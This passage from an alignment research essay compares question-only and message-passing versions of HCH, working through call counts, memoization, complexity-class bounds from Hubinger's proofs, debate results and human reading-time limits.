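A message-passing system can stay within such a limit if an agent keeps most of her past behind pointers. Ought's *Patchwork*, an open-source test program for HCH, comes close to this design. Ought built it between March and July 2018, according to its *Progress update* (2018). A Patchwork user sees one "context" at a time, made up of a question, a scratchpad, a list of subquestions and a pointer to the previous workspace. She can ask a subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. The answers to her subquestions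 stay closed until she opens them. Ought assumes in Patchwork that H is deterministic.

Patchwork sets no limit on the scratchpad or the list of subquestions, so a designer would have to add one. Each workspace links to its predecessor, and H can often use that link to infer what an earlier copy did, but she cannot recover which pointers that copy opened. The event records need this information because the numbering above counts opening a pointer as an event.

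Finally, H must be able to look up the input. A short q can be included in every question, but a long one is harder because no subquestion can be about a part of the input that nobody can reach. Yang and colleagues make the same point about searching for a single fact in a long document. Recursion doesn't shorten the text a copy must read, and it helps only once she has the relevant passage or a way to fetch it. If the input is a novel, the tree needs an outside source that can answer "What is passage 312?"

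Under these assumptions, the questions stay very short. Naming each event in a run of T events takes about log₁₀ T digits, so 30 digits are enough for 10³⁰ events. An answer can be longer because it contains everything the acting copy had in front of her, but T affects its length only through the digits in its event numbers. Yang and colleagues likewise find that, for Turing machines, each copy needs the input plus a number of symbols proportional to log T.

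### The number of calls

The Turing machine is a good place to see what these short questions cost. Let S(i) be the number of calls needed to answer p:i, including the call to the copy who receives it, and let C(i) be the largest number needed for any p:i:j. With the corrected rules, a copy asks at most one question of each kind about the step before:

S(i) ≤ 1 + S(i−1) + C(i−1)

C(i) ≤ 1 + S(i−1) + C(i−1)

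Both call counts start at 1. Each step at most doubles them and adds one, so after i steps neither exceeds 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1. A head that always moves right into new cells reaches this limit, which is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls for 100 steps.

If H asks for both neighbours, as in the published rules, the first line becomes S(i) ≤ 1 + S(i−1) + 2C(i−1). The number of calls can then grow by a factor of up to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, per step. It grows fastest for a machine whose head never moves at all, because H then follows both neighbouring cells all the way back to step 0 for nothing. How much the second neighbour costs depends on the machine:

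| Movement of the head over 100 steps | Calls if H asks only for the cell she needs | Calls if H asks for both neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 101 | 3.9 × 10³⁸ |
| Goes back and forth between two cells | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁵ |
| Always moves right | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³⁵ |

The middle row is lower in the first column because H's search for a cell's content ends when it reaches the last step at which the head was on that cell. H's searches are shorter when the machine keeps returning to the same cells.

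Yang and colleagues get a higher bound, which quadruples with each step. Their copies ask separately for the state, the head's position and the symbol under the head, and each question triggers its own recomputation of the others. Over 100 steps, the bound grows by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The form of the questions can therefore change the amount of computation by many orders of magnitude, even when the underlying idea is the same.

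For message passing, the clerk asks about event t − 1 and at most one event before that. If E(t) is the largest number of event questions needed for event t, then

E(t) ≤ 1 + E(t−1) + E(t−2)

This is the rule for Fibonacci numbers with one added each time, and the count grows by a factor of about 1.62 per event. A plain back-and-forth conversation, like the one about the lake, is already the worst case. Event 4 takes 12 event questions, and each of those needs one more question for H's own decision, which makes 24 in all. Event 100 takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ event questions and as many decision questions. For the run of 10³⁰ events with 30-digit names, the number of calls would have about 2 × 10²⁹ digits.

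For a short run, H should carry the state. A machine that runs for 100 steps visits at most 101 cells, so on a short input H can copy the whole tape into each of about a hundred questions without making any of them hard to read. H should consider recomputing the state only when it no longer fits in a question.

H can also combine the two methods. If a question about step 100 includes the tape as it was at step 50, the question is longer, but the copies have to go back only 50 steps. The worst case then drops from 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls to about 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

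### Memoization

Nearly all of these calls repeat a question that some other copy has already answered. Memoization removes the repetition without changing any answer, because H is deterministic.

For 100 steps of a Turing machine, there are 101 possible questions about the state and the symbol under the head. Questions about other cells are also limited, because a search moves at most one cell further from the head for each step it goes back. Counting from the head, H can ask only about cells −1 and 1 at step 99, only about cells −2 to 2 other than 0 at step 98, and so on down to 200 cells at step 0. These add up to 10,100, for a total of 10,201 (101²) possible questions. Any particular machine needs fewer. A machine whose head always moves right needs 5,151 if H asks only for the cells she needs.

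Message passing needs even fewer questions. Event 100 needs at most 101 event questions and 101 decisions, because H never has to ask what a text contained at a particular time. The text at event 12 never changes, so the number 12 is enough to identify it, whereas the content of a tape cell depends on the step. In Zhu's version, copies can overwrite a shared memory, so H would again have to ask questions such as "What did note 7 contain just before event 90?" and go back through the events until she found the last change. The number of distinct questions could then grow with the square of the length of the run, as it does for the Turing machine.

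A stored answer helps only if the new question is worded exactly like the old one. A copy who asks for "the state after two steps" gets no benefit from an earlier answer about "step 2", so the instructions should fix the form of each question. Patchwork handles part of this automatically by giving duplicate texts the same address and, when a context recurs, repeating H's earlier action without asking her again.

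Ought also found that stored answers are much less useful when each question includes a budget for how many calls the copy may use, because two questions that differ only in this number count as different. Ought suggests rounding the budget to the nearest power of ten or hiding it behind a pointer. Recomputation does not need budgets to prevent endless loops, because the step number falls with every question.

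Memoization also brings back the memory that the question-only rules removed. The nodes still have none, but something has to store the answers, and after 10³⁰ events there are at least 10³⁰ of them. Yang and colleagues therefore treat memoization as an addition to their basic model and keep the answers in external storage. This is reasonable for anyone who wants to run the tree, as long as they count that storage among the resources the tree uses.

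In iterated amplification, nobody runs the full tree, because H puts her subquestions to the trained model M. To answer a question about step 100, she only has to ask M about step 99 and about one or two cells. M's answers replace the stored ones. But the answer for step 100 is correct only if M's answers for step 99 are, and those depend on step 98. If M is wrong about step 12, H can follow her instructions perfectly at step 13 and still be wrong.

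### The length of the chain

Memoization does not shorten the longest chain of questions. The copy who answers for step 100 waits for the copy at step 99, who waits for the copy at step 98, and so on down to step 0. The depth of the tree therefore equals the number of steps. If each copy needs a minute for her own work, the answer takes at least 101 minutes, however many people work on it. The ideal HCH has no such delay, but it still needs a deep enough tree. Ought's scheme has a fixed budget of n calls, so it cannot reach step n or beyond in this way.

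The unfinished work of all the waiting copies also has to be stored. Yang and colleagues distinguish between local space, the length of the longest single context, and global space, the total length of the active context and all the suspended ones. Recomputation makes local space very small and global space very large. In the run of 10³⁰ events, no copy has to read much more than q, a few 30-digit numbers and the text that one agent would have in front of her, while up to 10³⁰ other copies wait for answers. Computers can keep suspended contexts in ordinary storage, outside the text the model reads. A chain of real people would need their notes kept in the same way.

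## When the two kinds of tree can solve the same problems

Carrying the state makes questions long, and recomputing it makes the tree deep. The limits on question length and tree depth therefore determine whether question-only HCH can solve everything that message-passing HCH can. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them, gives exact answers for different limits.

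### Four classes of problems

The theory deals mostly with yes-or-no problems, and it measures cost against n, the length of the input. A cost is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Four classes matter for HCH:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps.
- **PSPACE** contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
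- **EXP** contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- **R** contains every decidable problem, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. There is no limit on time or memory.

Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with little memory has a limited number of configurations. For example, a machine with 10 states, two symbols and 20 tape cells has 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ configurations, or about 210 million. If it runs for more steps than that, it must return to an earlier configuration and then repeat itself forever.

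Some problems in EXP provably lie outside P, and some in R provably lie outside EXP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P or smaller than EXP, although most researchers expect both. Yang and colleagues note that the generalized form of Go is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in EXP.

### What it means to "access" a class

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger asks which classes various training schemes can "access". A scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in it, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A model is optimal if it has the lowest possible training loss given H's strategy. Hubinger assumes that H can solve everything in P and nothing beyond it, and he puts no limit on the model's power.

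He also gives H oracle access to the model. An oracle is a black box that answers any question in a single step, so H spends time only on writing her question and reading the answer. This matters because H's own work in the proofs is one small step and some copying, and everything else happens inside the model. One commenter first denied that the post relied on this assumption but, after rereading the proofs and talking to Hubinger, agreed that H could not finish in polynomial time without it.

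H may use a different strategy for each problem, so somebody must already know an algorithm that solves it. Another commenter pointed out that knowing a problem is in P isn't enough to find the algorithm. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem runs in constant time, but writing it requires the proof. Hubinger's theorems are about whether the tree can carry out a known algorithm, not whether H could discover one.

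All his results are lower bounds, meaning they show what a tree can solve but not what it can't. He first proved that question-only HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, by having H carry the machine's tape in the question, and then every problem in EXP, by having her ask about earlier steps. With pointers, he proved that HCH can solve every problem in R. The gap between EXP and R doesn't establish that pointers help, because that would also require an upper bound for the tree without them.

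### The tape behind pointers

The proof for R differs from the PSPACE proof only in how H represents the tape in her question. She still writes down the machine's state and the symbol under the head, but she replaces the tape on each side of the head with a pointer to a linked list. Each list starts at the cell beside the head, and each entry contains one symbol and a pointer to the next entry.

Suppose the tape contains a, b, c, d and e, the head is on c, and the machine writes X and moves right:

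```
Before:  left #1    symbol c    right #3
         #1 = (b, #2)     #2 = (a, end)
         #3 = (d, #4)     #4 = (e, end)

After:   left #5    symbol d    right #4
         #5 = (X, #1)
```

H opens #3 to find the next symbol and creates one new entry, #5. She never looks at a or e. Apart from the time H spends copying the original problem into the next question, each step takes the same small effort however long the tape is. The tree can therefore imitate any machine that eventually stops, which is all that R requires.

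Hubinger uses doubly linked lists, where each entry points to both its neighbours. Singly linked lists are enough, because H always enters them at the head. They are also the only kind that works under Ought's rules, because those rules let a text point only to older texts.

The proof ignores the space needed to store the pointers. H can use short labels such as #1, but the system that stores the texts has to keep addresses that get longer as the run goes on, and it needs unlimited space for them.

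### No limit on the length of a question

Neither kind of tree can solve a problem outside R if a computer can carry out H's instructions. The computer could run the whole tree, so a tree that always finishes is an algorithm that always finishes. Message-passing HCH therefore solves exactly the problems in R.

Question-only HCH can match this if H's time may grow with the length of the question she is asked. This is derived from Hubinger's PSPACE proof, but he did not publish it as a result. Each question contains the Turing machine's tape, and the machine reaches at most one new cell per step, so each question is at most slightly longer than the one before. H reads the question, changes the part near the head and copies the rest, which takes time proportional to the question's length. If she always gets that much time, she can keep passing the tape on until the machine stops, however long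 the tape becomes.

The two trees then solve the same problems, and pointers only spare the copies the work of rereading and recopying the tape.

Hubinger got PSPACE from this strategy because he measured H's time against the length of the original problem. His definition of question-only HCH doesn't settle whether to measure it this way, since he allows questions of any finite length but also says that H's polynomial running time keeps her answers polynomial in size. In a proof about another scheme, he explicitly limited question length by having H return an empty answer to any question too long for her to understand.

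### Questions of polynomial length

Now suppose that the length of every question and answer, and the time H takes, must stay below a fixed polynomial in n. Hubinger's second proof still works, because a step number below an exponential limit has only polynomially many digits. Question-only HCH can therefore solve at least every problem in EXP.

It can't solve anything more. Hubinger did not prove this upper bound, but it follows from counting the questions. With an alphabet of k characters and a maximum length of m, there are fewer than kᵐ⁺¹ possible questions, which is exponential in n when m is polynomial. A computer can find all the answers as follows:

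1. It lists every possible question and leaves the answers blank.
2. It takes each unanswered question in turn and follows H's instructions. Whenever H would ask a subquestion, it looks for the answer in the list.
3. If that answer is still blank, it leaves the question for later. If H reaches an answer, it writes the answer down.
4. It goes through the list again and again until a whole pass adds nothing new.

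The first pass answers at least the questions for which H needs no help, and the second answers at least those that depend only on these. A question whose tree has d levels gets its answer within d passes. If there are N questions, the computer makes at most N + 1 passes, because every pass except the last adds an answer. It follows H's instructions at most N times per pass, or N(N + 1) times in total. That number is exponential in n, so the problem is in EXP. The tree itself may make far more calls, but only because it doesn't memoize answers.

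Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer used the same kind of table in *Alternation* (1981), a paper on a type of Turing machine that can split into several copies of itself. They described it as a parallel machine whose processes start child processes, wait for each to report acceptance or rejection, and combine the reports. A child process ends once it has reported. This closely resembles question-only HCH, which Christiano described 35 years later, except that it doesn't involve a human.

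The parent process has less freedom than H. It can accept if all its offspring accept, or if at least one does, whereas H gets answers in text and can choose her next question after reading them. The machine can make up for this by guessing all the questions H would ask and the answers she would get while working on a question. It checks that H would act that way and starts one offspring to check each guessed answer. It accepts only if every check succeeds.

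Chandra and colleagues proved that these machines, with polynomial memory, solve exactly the problems in EXP. Their proof of the lower bound uses a machine that works backwards from one tape cell at one time step, much as Hubinger's H does. Yang and colleagues use this result to give a second proof of their theorem about recursive language models.

Pointers therefore make a difference when questions have polynomial length. One example is the problem of deciding whether a program n symbols long stops within 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps. With pointers, H can run the program and keep the step counter in a linked list. Without them, she cannot write down the number of a late step, which has about 10³⁰ binary digits for a program of 100 symbols. No other strategy would work without pointers either, because the problem lies outside EXP and the table argument covers every strategy she might use.

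### A limit on depth

H's strategy for EXP needs a chain of questions as long as the run it imitates, which may be exponential in n. If the depth of the tree must also be polynomial, question-only HCH solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result is also a derivation.

For the upper bound, a computer goes through the tree one branch at a time. It stores only the notes of the copies who are waiting for an answer and erases each finished branch. With 1,000 levels and 2,000 words of notes at each, it stores two million words, even if the tree has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes. Chandra and colleagues use the same method to show that an ordinary machine can imitate an alternating machine with as many units of memory as the alternating machine takes steps.

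The lower bound needs more care than one might expect. Hubinger's strategy of carrying the tape adds a level for every step, and a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps. H can get around this by asking for larger jumps. Let A(c, k) be the configuration that the machine reaches 2ᵏ steps after configuration c. Then

A(c, k) = A(A(c, k−1), k−1)

H first asks for the configuration halfway through, then asks where the machine gets to from there in the same number of steps. When k is 0, she takes the single step herself. If the machine has already stopped, its configuration stays the same. For a run of a million steps, k = 20 is enough, and the longest chain contains 21 copies instead of a million. The tree makes about 2.1 million calls. The computation takes no less time than before, because H can't ask her second question until she has the answer to the first.

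H can ask for the same jumps over an exponentially long tape by passing a pointer to the configuration instead of the configuration itself. A message-passing tree of polynomial depth can therefore solve every problem in EXP. It can't solve any others, because it has at most exponentially many calls and a computer could run them all in exponential time. If PSPACE and EXP turned out to be the same class, the two kinds of tree could solve the same problems when limited to polynomial depth.

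The depth limit matters for iterated amplification because each round of training adds about one level to the tree the model approximates. Hubinger's result for EXP describes a model that has reached the optimum. A model trained from scratch on plain questions for a polynomial number of rounds would approximate a tree of polynomial depth, so it would be limited to PSPACE even if every round worked perfectly.

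### Questions of fixed length

A person's limit on question length does not grow with the problem. If a question can have at most 1,000 characters, drawn from 26 letters and the space, H can pose only about 10¹⁴³¹ different questions. In complexity theory, a problem has inputs of every length, so question-only HCH can solve only a finite part of it. Any finite part is in P, because a program could contain a list of the answers.

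With pointers, message-passing HCH can in principle still solve everything in R under the same limit, so the theoretical gap between the two kinds of tree is widest here. H can put the original problem behind a pointer as well, which keeps every message in the same short form however long the input and the tape are.

In practice, a thousand characters are enough to number far more steps than a question-only tree would have the people, computers or time to carry out. If the original question takes up 100 of them and the step number is written in letters, H can tell more than 10⁹⁰⁰ steps apart. The fixed limit matters much sooner for inputs too long to fit into a question.

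Chandra and colleagues cover a limit between the polynomial and the fixed one. Their machines keep the input on a separate tape that does not count towards memory, and with memory proportional to log n they solve exactly the problems in P. Question-only HCH solves exactly the same problems if the length of questions can be proportional to log n and each copy can look up single symbols of the input. The number of possible questions is then polynomial in n, so a computer can fill in the whole table in polynomial time.

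The table summarizes these limits. For message-passing HCH, they apply to the text a copy sees, which excludes whatever is behind unopened pointers. Hubinger proved the two lower bounds in the second row, and the other entries are derivations.

| Limit | Question-only HCH solves | Message-passing HCH solves |
|---|---|---|
| H's time grows with the question, and questions have no limit | R | R |
| Questions polynomial in n | EXP | R |
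| Questions and depth polynomial in n | PSPACE | EXP |
| Questions proportional to log n, with the input available for lookup | P | R |
| Questions of fixed length | Finitely many inputs | R |
| Questions and total number of calls polynomial in n | P | P |

In the last row, a computer can run either tree in polynomial time, so neither can solve anything outside P. Question-only HCH can also imitate the message-passing tree, because the full record of a polynomial run is short enough to include in each question. The two trees can therefore solve different problems only if at least one makes more than a polynomial number of calls.

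### What the classes show about people

Hubinger's theorems assume a person who can solve every problem in P and a trained model with the lowest possible loss. No such person or model exists, and commenters on his post disagreed about how much the theorems mean without those assumptions.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, read the proofs as analogies in which the polynomial-time algorithm stands for a human and the larger class stands for what that human can do with help. He compared the theorems to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The conditions of those convergence proofs never hold exactly, but he has more faith in an algorithm that started from such a proof and was then adapted to practice.

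Shah found these analogies weaker than the one in an earlier proof about debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The debate proof treats narrowing down a disagreement as a path through a two-player game, which resembles what the debaters would do, but he did not expect HCH to work by simulating Turing machines. This objection applies less to numbering the events in a message-passing run, because every step there is an ordinary decision by H.

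Another commenter took the theorems literally and used them to argue against the schemes. Physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, but an optimal model for HCH could, so nobody can build one. The existing arguments for the safety of HCH are about optimal models, so they don't cover any model that somebody could build.

Shah replied that if P stands for what H can solve, the first premise means that no machine can solve a problem that H cannot, which is much less plausible. Hubinger agreed with the gist of the conclusion, that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models. He did not think this was necessarily bad for the schemes, because researchers could look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

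The first premise is also false as stated. Another commenter pointed out that computers have algorithms for problems outside P, and that these become impractical only as the inputs grow. Shah had made a similar point about people: "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". He can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete and probably outside P. But he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

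This is the better objection, and it counts against using the classes to choose between the two kinds of HCH. Any tree that people could have the resources to run belongs in the last row of the table, where pointers don't change the class and Hubinger's H could solve every problem without help. But the amount of work can still differ enormously, as it does between carrying a short tape and recomputing it. For a practical choice, the useful parts of the proofs are the strategies and how much reading, how many calls and how much depth they require.

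The objection about the optimum also has force, because the theorems require every answer in a long chain to be right. If each answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a chain of a million answers is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Such errors may not show up in the training loss. Hubinger's loss is an average over all questions, and since there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ questions of 100 characters, some have a weight below 10⁻³⁰. A model can be confidently wrong about one of these and still have an almost perfect loss. Developers could give more weight to the questions that H's strategy uses, but an exponentially long run uses exponentially many of them.

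Later work on debate has dealt with part of this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats an AI system's reasoning as a computation whose steps a human can judge. With a suitable debate between two AI systems, a constant number of human judgements is enough to check the result, however many it would take to check every step. The honest debater's work also stays bounded even if its opponent does far more. It is still unknown how little computing power the players need. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists among its research problems a form of debate in which one player needs a certain factor more computing power than the other, and asks for protocols that provably reach correct answers with less.

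### When H is a black box

The proofs treat H as an algorithm, but H is a person, and we can only study her judgement by asking her questions and seeing what she answers. In complexity theory, a result "relativises" if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. *The need to relativise in debate* (June 2025) proposes the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because humans look like black boxes.

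Some famous results fail this test. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of an answer. One prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, but the proof of this turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1. The verifier then catches false claims by testing the formulas at random values, such as x = 5. The verifier can't do this if part of the formula is "H accepts argument x", because H has no answer for an argument that is neither 0 nor 1. No other proof can fix this in general, because with a randomly chosen black box, one prover is almost certainly not enough for every problem in PSPACE.

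With two competing debaters, the judge can consult H whenever the formula calls for it, because the debaters take turns choosing values and she evaluates the formula only at the end, with ordinary zeros and ones. If the debaters can also share pointers into a table of unlimited size, the relativising results extend to the limits of computation. The post treats this last result as a curiosity, since no computer has unlimited internal state. In a reply below the post, Irving explained that the provers have to do unbounded work in the background while the verifier's work stays within a fixed polynomial. Hubinger's theorem for R divides the work the same way, giving each H a small task and putting unlimited storage behind the pointers.

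One can check Hubinger's proofs in the same way, though the post does not discuss question-only HCH. Suppose the machine that H imitates can write a question on its tape and consult a black box. If H carries the tape, she can see the whole question and consult the box herself. With pointers, she can do the same if the question is short enough for her to read.

The EXP strategy needs a small change because it relies on each tape symbol depending on only a few symbols one step earlier, whereas the box's answer may depend on every symbol of the question. H therefore has to ask for all those symbols, one by one, before she consults the box. She can do this if the machine's questions to the box have polynomial length, but no copy could read an exponentially long question. The upper bound still holds under the same restriction, because the computer that fills in the table only has to consult the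 box and record H's answers. The gap between EXP and R therefore doesn't depend on knowing how H reaches her judgements.

This depends on accepting those judgements as they are. If H consistently misjudges a certain kind of argument, the black box contains that mistake, and both trees reproduce it. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses this problem for debate. It models the ideal judgement as a tree, usually with the human consulted at the leaves. Running the whole tree is impractical, so the paper looks for protocols that skip most of it and partly protect the result from such errors.

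## What a human with limited reading time can be given

A person's reading speed sets the question cap. Ought gives H 15 minutes for each task. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies with 18,573 participants that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, H can read about 3,570 words in 15 minutes, with no time left to think or reply.

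### Fifteen minutes of reading

Psychologists long gave a higher figure, about 300 words a minute. Brysbaert recounts that this figure was based partly on a test in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that didn't fit. They read a little over 300 words a minute, but the paragraphs were written at primary-school level. On two similar tests with college-level paragraphs, students averaged 212 words a minute on one and between 130 and 154 on the other. H's task is closer to these harder tests, because she has to notice when a copy's answer contains a mistake.

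| Reading speed (words a minute) | Words in 15 minutes | Exchanges of 300 words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 300, the upper end for most adults | 4,500 | 15 |
| 238, the average | 3,570 | 11 |
| 175, the lower end for most adults | 2,625 | 8 |
| 130, the slowest result on the harder tests | 1,950 | 6 |
| 238, but with ten minutes kept for thinking and writing | 1,190 | 3 |

The last column applies to replay, where a fresh copy has to read the whole conversation before she can continue it. At the average speed she can read eleven exchanges. A twelfth would bring the transcript to 3,600 words, which is more than she has time for. If she keeps ten minutes for thinking and writing, she can read only three exchanges, which is enough to settle what somebody means by the size of a lake but not to argue about a difficult proof.

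Speed reading won't raise these numbers much. Brysbaert cites a review that found nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. A terser language probably wouldn't help either, since he could predict reading rates in other languages reasonably well from the number of words each needs to convey the same message.

Writing is even slower than reading. Suppose H types 40 words a minute and has to retype the state of a computation into her next question. A state of 510 words takes her about two minutes to read and almost 13 minutes to type, which leaves no time for anything else. The tree therefore needs a copy-and-paste function. This doesn't change the rules, because the nodes still exchange only plain text.

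H can also write a summary instead of passing on the full record. In one of Ought's simplest schemes, n workers take turns on the same problem, and each can leave notes for the next as long as there is time to write and read them. If a summary takes 30 words per exchange, H can read a summary of about 119 exchanges in her 15 minutes, but she loses whatever it leaves out.

Whether a pointer would help her depends on what it refers to. It might be text the tree has produced, text from outside the tree, or an agent who has learned something.

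### Text the tree has produced

A question-only tree doesn't need pointers to its own work, because H can name a text and have another copy produce it again. Suppose the tree must write a 100,000-word report on bridges. No single answer can contain the report, but the user can ask for passage 1, then passage 2, and so on. If each passage has 1,190 words, which a copy can read in five minutes, the report has 85 passages. The copies who write them never communicate, but the passages will belong to the same report as long as H is deterministic and every copy can recover the same outline.

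Suppose passage 40 has to agree with passage 3. The copy who writes passage 40 asks for passage 3 and reads it. With pointers, she would open #3 and read the same 1,190 words. The pointer avoids the calls needed to produce passage 3 again, but she spends just as long reading. She can't read all 39 earlier passages in either tree, because that would take more than three hours. She has to ask something narrower, such as "What length does the report give for the main span?", and get back a single line.

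Bookkeeping for recomputation also uses up some of the cap. To recover one event of a message-passing run, the clerk may need the records of two earlier events, and each record contains everything the acting copy had in front of her. If the original question and the instructions take up 170 words, they leave room for two records of 1,700 words each. Each agent in the imitated run can therefore be given at most about half of what H could read in 15 minutes.

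### Text from outside the tree

No tree can recompute a text that it didn't produce. If somebody gives the user a novel longer than the cap, a question-only tree cannot receive it, however cleverly the user shortens it.

To prove this, suppose that the user condenses the text into a code before she knows what she will want to ask about it. The root question consists of this code and her query. Let there be k characters in the alphabet, with k at least 2, and room for a code of up to m characters. The number of possible codes is

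1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ = (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1) < kᵐ⁺¹

But there are kᵐ⁺¹ different texts of m + 1 characters, which is more than the number of codes, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two texts must share a code. Suppose they differ at character i. If the user asks "What is character i?", the root question is the same for both texts, so a deterministic tree gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

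With an alphabet of only a and b and codes of at most two characters, there are seven codes, including the empty one, but eight three-letter texts, so at least two texts must share a code. With an alphabet of 27 characters and codes of at most 1,000 characters, each code has to stand for about 10¹⁴³¹ different 2,000-character texts on average.

Subquestions cannot fix this, because everything below the root depends only on the root question and on H. Coin tosses don't help either, because each answer is still as likely for one text as for the other, so the tree cannot be right more than half the time on both.

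The order of events matters in this proof, because a user who already knows she will ask about character i can put just that character into the question. But then she has done the searching herself. Real English is more predictable than a random string of letters, so a computer can compress it, but H would still have to unpack the text and read it at 238 words a minute.

The user could instead cut the novel into pieces and start a separate tree for each. To count how often a word appears in a 100,000-word novel, she would send at least 29 pieces and add up the counts. This works, but she is then doing a node's job and remembering the intermediate results, which the tree was supposed to do for her.

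For outside text, then, pointers make a real difference, because copies all over the tree can open different passages and together reach every word.

A library that every copy can consult has the same effect. Ought suggests giving H a function that looks things up in Google or Wikipedia, which it considers acceptable when the information changes slowly compared with the time needed to solve the problem. The root question then only has to name the novel, and any copy can fetch passage 312. If L is the library, the equation for question-only HCH becomes

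A(q) = H(q, A, L)

The proof no longer applies, because the answer now depends on L as well as on the wording of q.

For the tree to remain question-only, copies must be able to read the library but not write to it, since a library they could change would be the shared memory of Zhu's version. The contents should also stay the same during a run. If somebody edits an article halfway through, two copies can give different answers to the same question. A dated snapshot would prevent this.

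Some outside sources, such as a user in conversation or a computer that keeps its state for longer than 15 minutes, change every time H uses them. Ought points out that copies with direct access to such a source would interfere with one another. One of its proposals is a pointer that nobody can copy. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the reply comes with a new one. Another is to rerun the whole tree after each outside reply, with a pointer to everything observed so far. A question-only tree can be rerun this way too if somebody outside it adds the new observations to the library between runs.

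### Skill that a newcomer cannot learn in time

A library can contain a calculus textbook, but it can't make H good at calculus. To use a skill that she doesn't have, she must read the instructions, practise, and then do the task:

reading time + practice time + working time ≤ time limit

A better textbook shortens the reading and perhaps some of the practice, but no textbook is enough if the necessary practice takes longer than the time limit.

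Zhu discusses such a case in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, asking how HCH could work out how to build a rocket if H doesn't know calculus. Zhu thinks this sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, which could accumulate the knowledge in its shared external memory. Each human would then be like an ant in a colony, doing a small job for a larger system that does the thinking.

In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked how hard a problem a tree could solve if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano replied that the answer depends on the human but was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the model allowed pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

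Such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, which is 1,111,111,111. If each works for one day, together they do about three million person-years of work. A billion of them, or nine in ten, are on the lowest level and have nobody to ask.

In reply, cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at different levels of the tree would typically do with their day. Christiano did not answer in the thread.

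The objection is strong because three million years of work don't help someone who has to use calculus on the day she first hears of it. In eight hours she could read about 114,000 words, which may cover a textbook but leaves no time for the exercises. Zhu's FAQ contains a similar estimate, that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows no mathematics beyond arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection. But that person could build on what she learned in earlier years, whereas each person in the tree begins with whatever H knew at the start.

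H can sometimes replace a skill with a lot of simple work. Suppose a rocket has a mass of 100 tonnes, of which 80 are fuel, and its exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres per second. Calculus shows that burning all the fuel in empty space adds 3,000 × ln(100/20), or about 4,830 metres per second, to its speed. Somebody who knows only arithmetic can estimate the speed gained from each tonne of fuel and add up the results. When the rocket has a mass of m tonnes, the next tonne of fuel adds roughly 3,000/m metres per second, so the first tonne adds 30 and the last adds 143. H can ask ten copies to work out eight tonnes each, then add their answers to get about 4,770 metres per second. The error is a little over 1 percent, and she can reduce it by taking smaller steps.

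None of these copies knows calculus or needs a pointer. But somebody had to think of cutting the burn into small steps, which is one of the main ideas of calculus. A person can follow such a method after reading half a page about it, but inventing it is much harder. For Christiano's guess to be right, the tree must invent a great many such methods in a row.

In the same thread, Vaniver described how H might try to prove a mathematical conjecture. H decides she could prove it if she had lemmas A, B and C, and asks for each of them. The copy who gets A may ask for smaller lemmas, until a copy receives one she can prove on her own. This eases the reading limit, since a lemma may take one line to state even if its proof took months, and the copy who uses it doesn't have to understand the proof. Vaniver noted that the tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful in many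 branches.

This is a good reason for Christiano to ask for pointers, which let H pass a finished proof from one branch to another without reading it. Without them, she has to either paste the proof into her questions, which takes up other people's reading time, or have somebody prove the lemma again, which uses up part of the 1.1 billion days. She also can't rely on recomputation for anything long, because a tree with ten levels cannot trace a computation back through thousands of steps.

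A pointer to an agent might meet cousin_it's objection, whereas whoever opens a pointer to a proof or a textbook still has to learn the subject. Under Ought's rules for message passing, H can ask ten copies in turn to send the same agent ten messages each. If every message gives the agent another day, she has studied calculus for 100 days by the time H gets back a pointer to her, @101. Any copy with this pointer can consult somebody who is fluent in calculus, and @101 never gets tired or forgets, because each conversation starts from the same state of mind. Her education takes a little over a hundred of the 1.1 billion days.

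A question-only tree cannot do the same. It can keep the agent's notes from those 100 days, but a fresh copy has only one day to turn them into a skill. Replay works if reading a record has the same effect on H as living through it, which is not true of a skill that takes months of practice. The ideal forms of the two trees therefore differ here, even if H is deterministic and her records are complete.

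The difference disappears in the practical form of message passing that Ought proposes for real people, because a different worker may handle each message. That worker would know no more calculus than anyone else who reads the notes.

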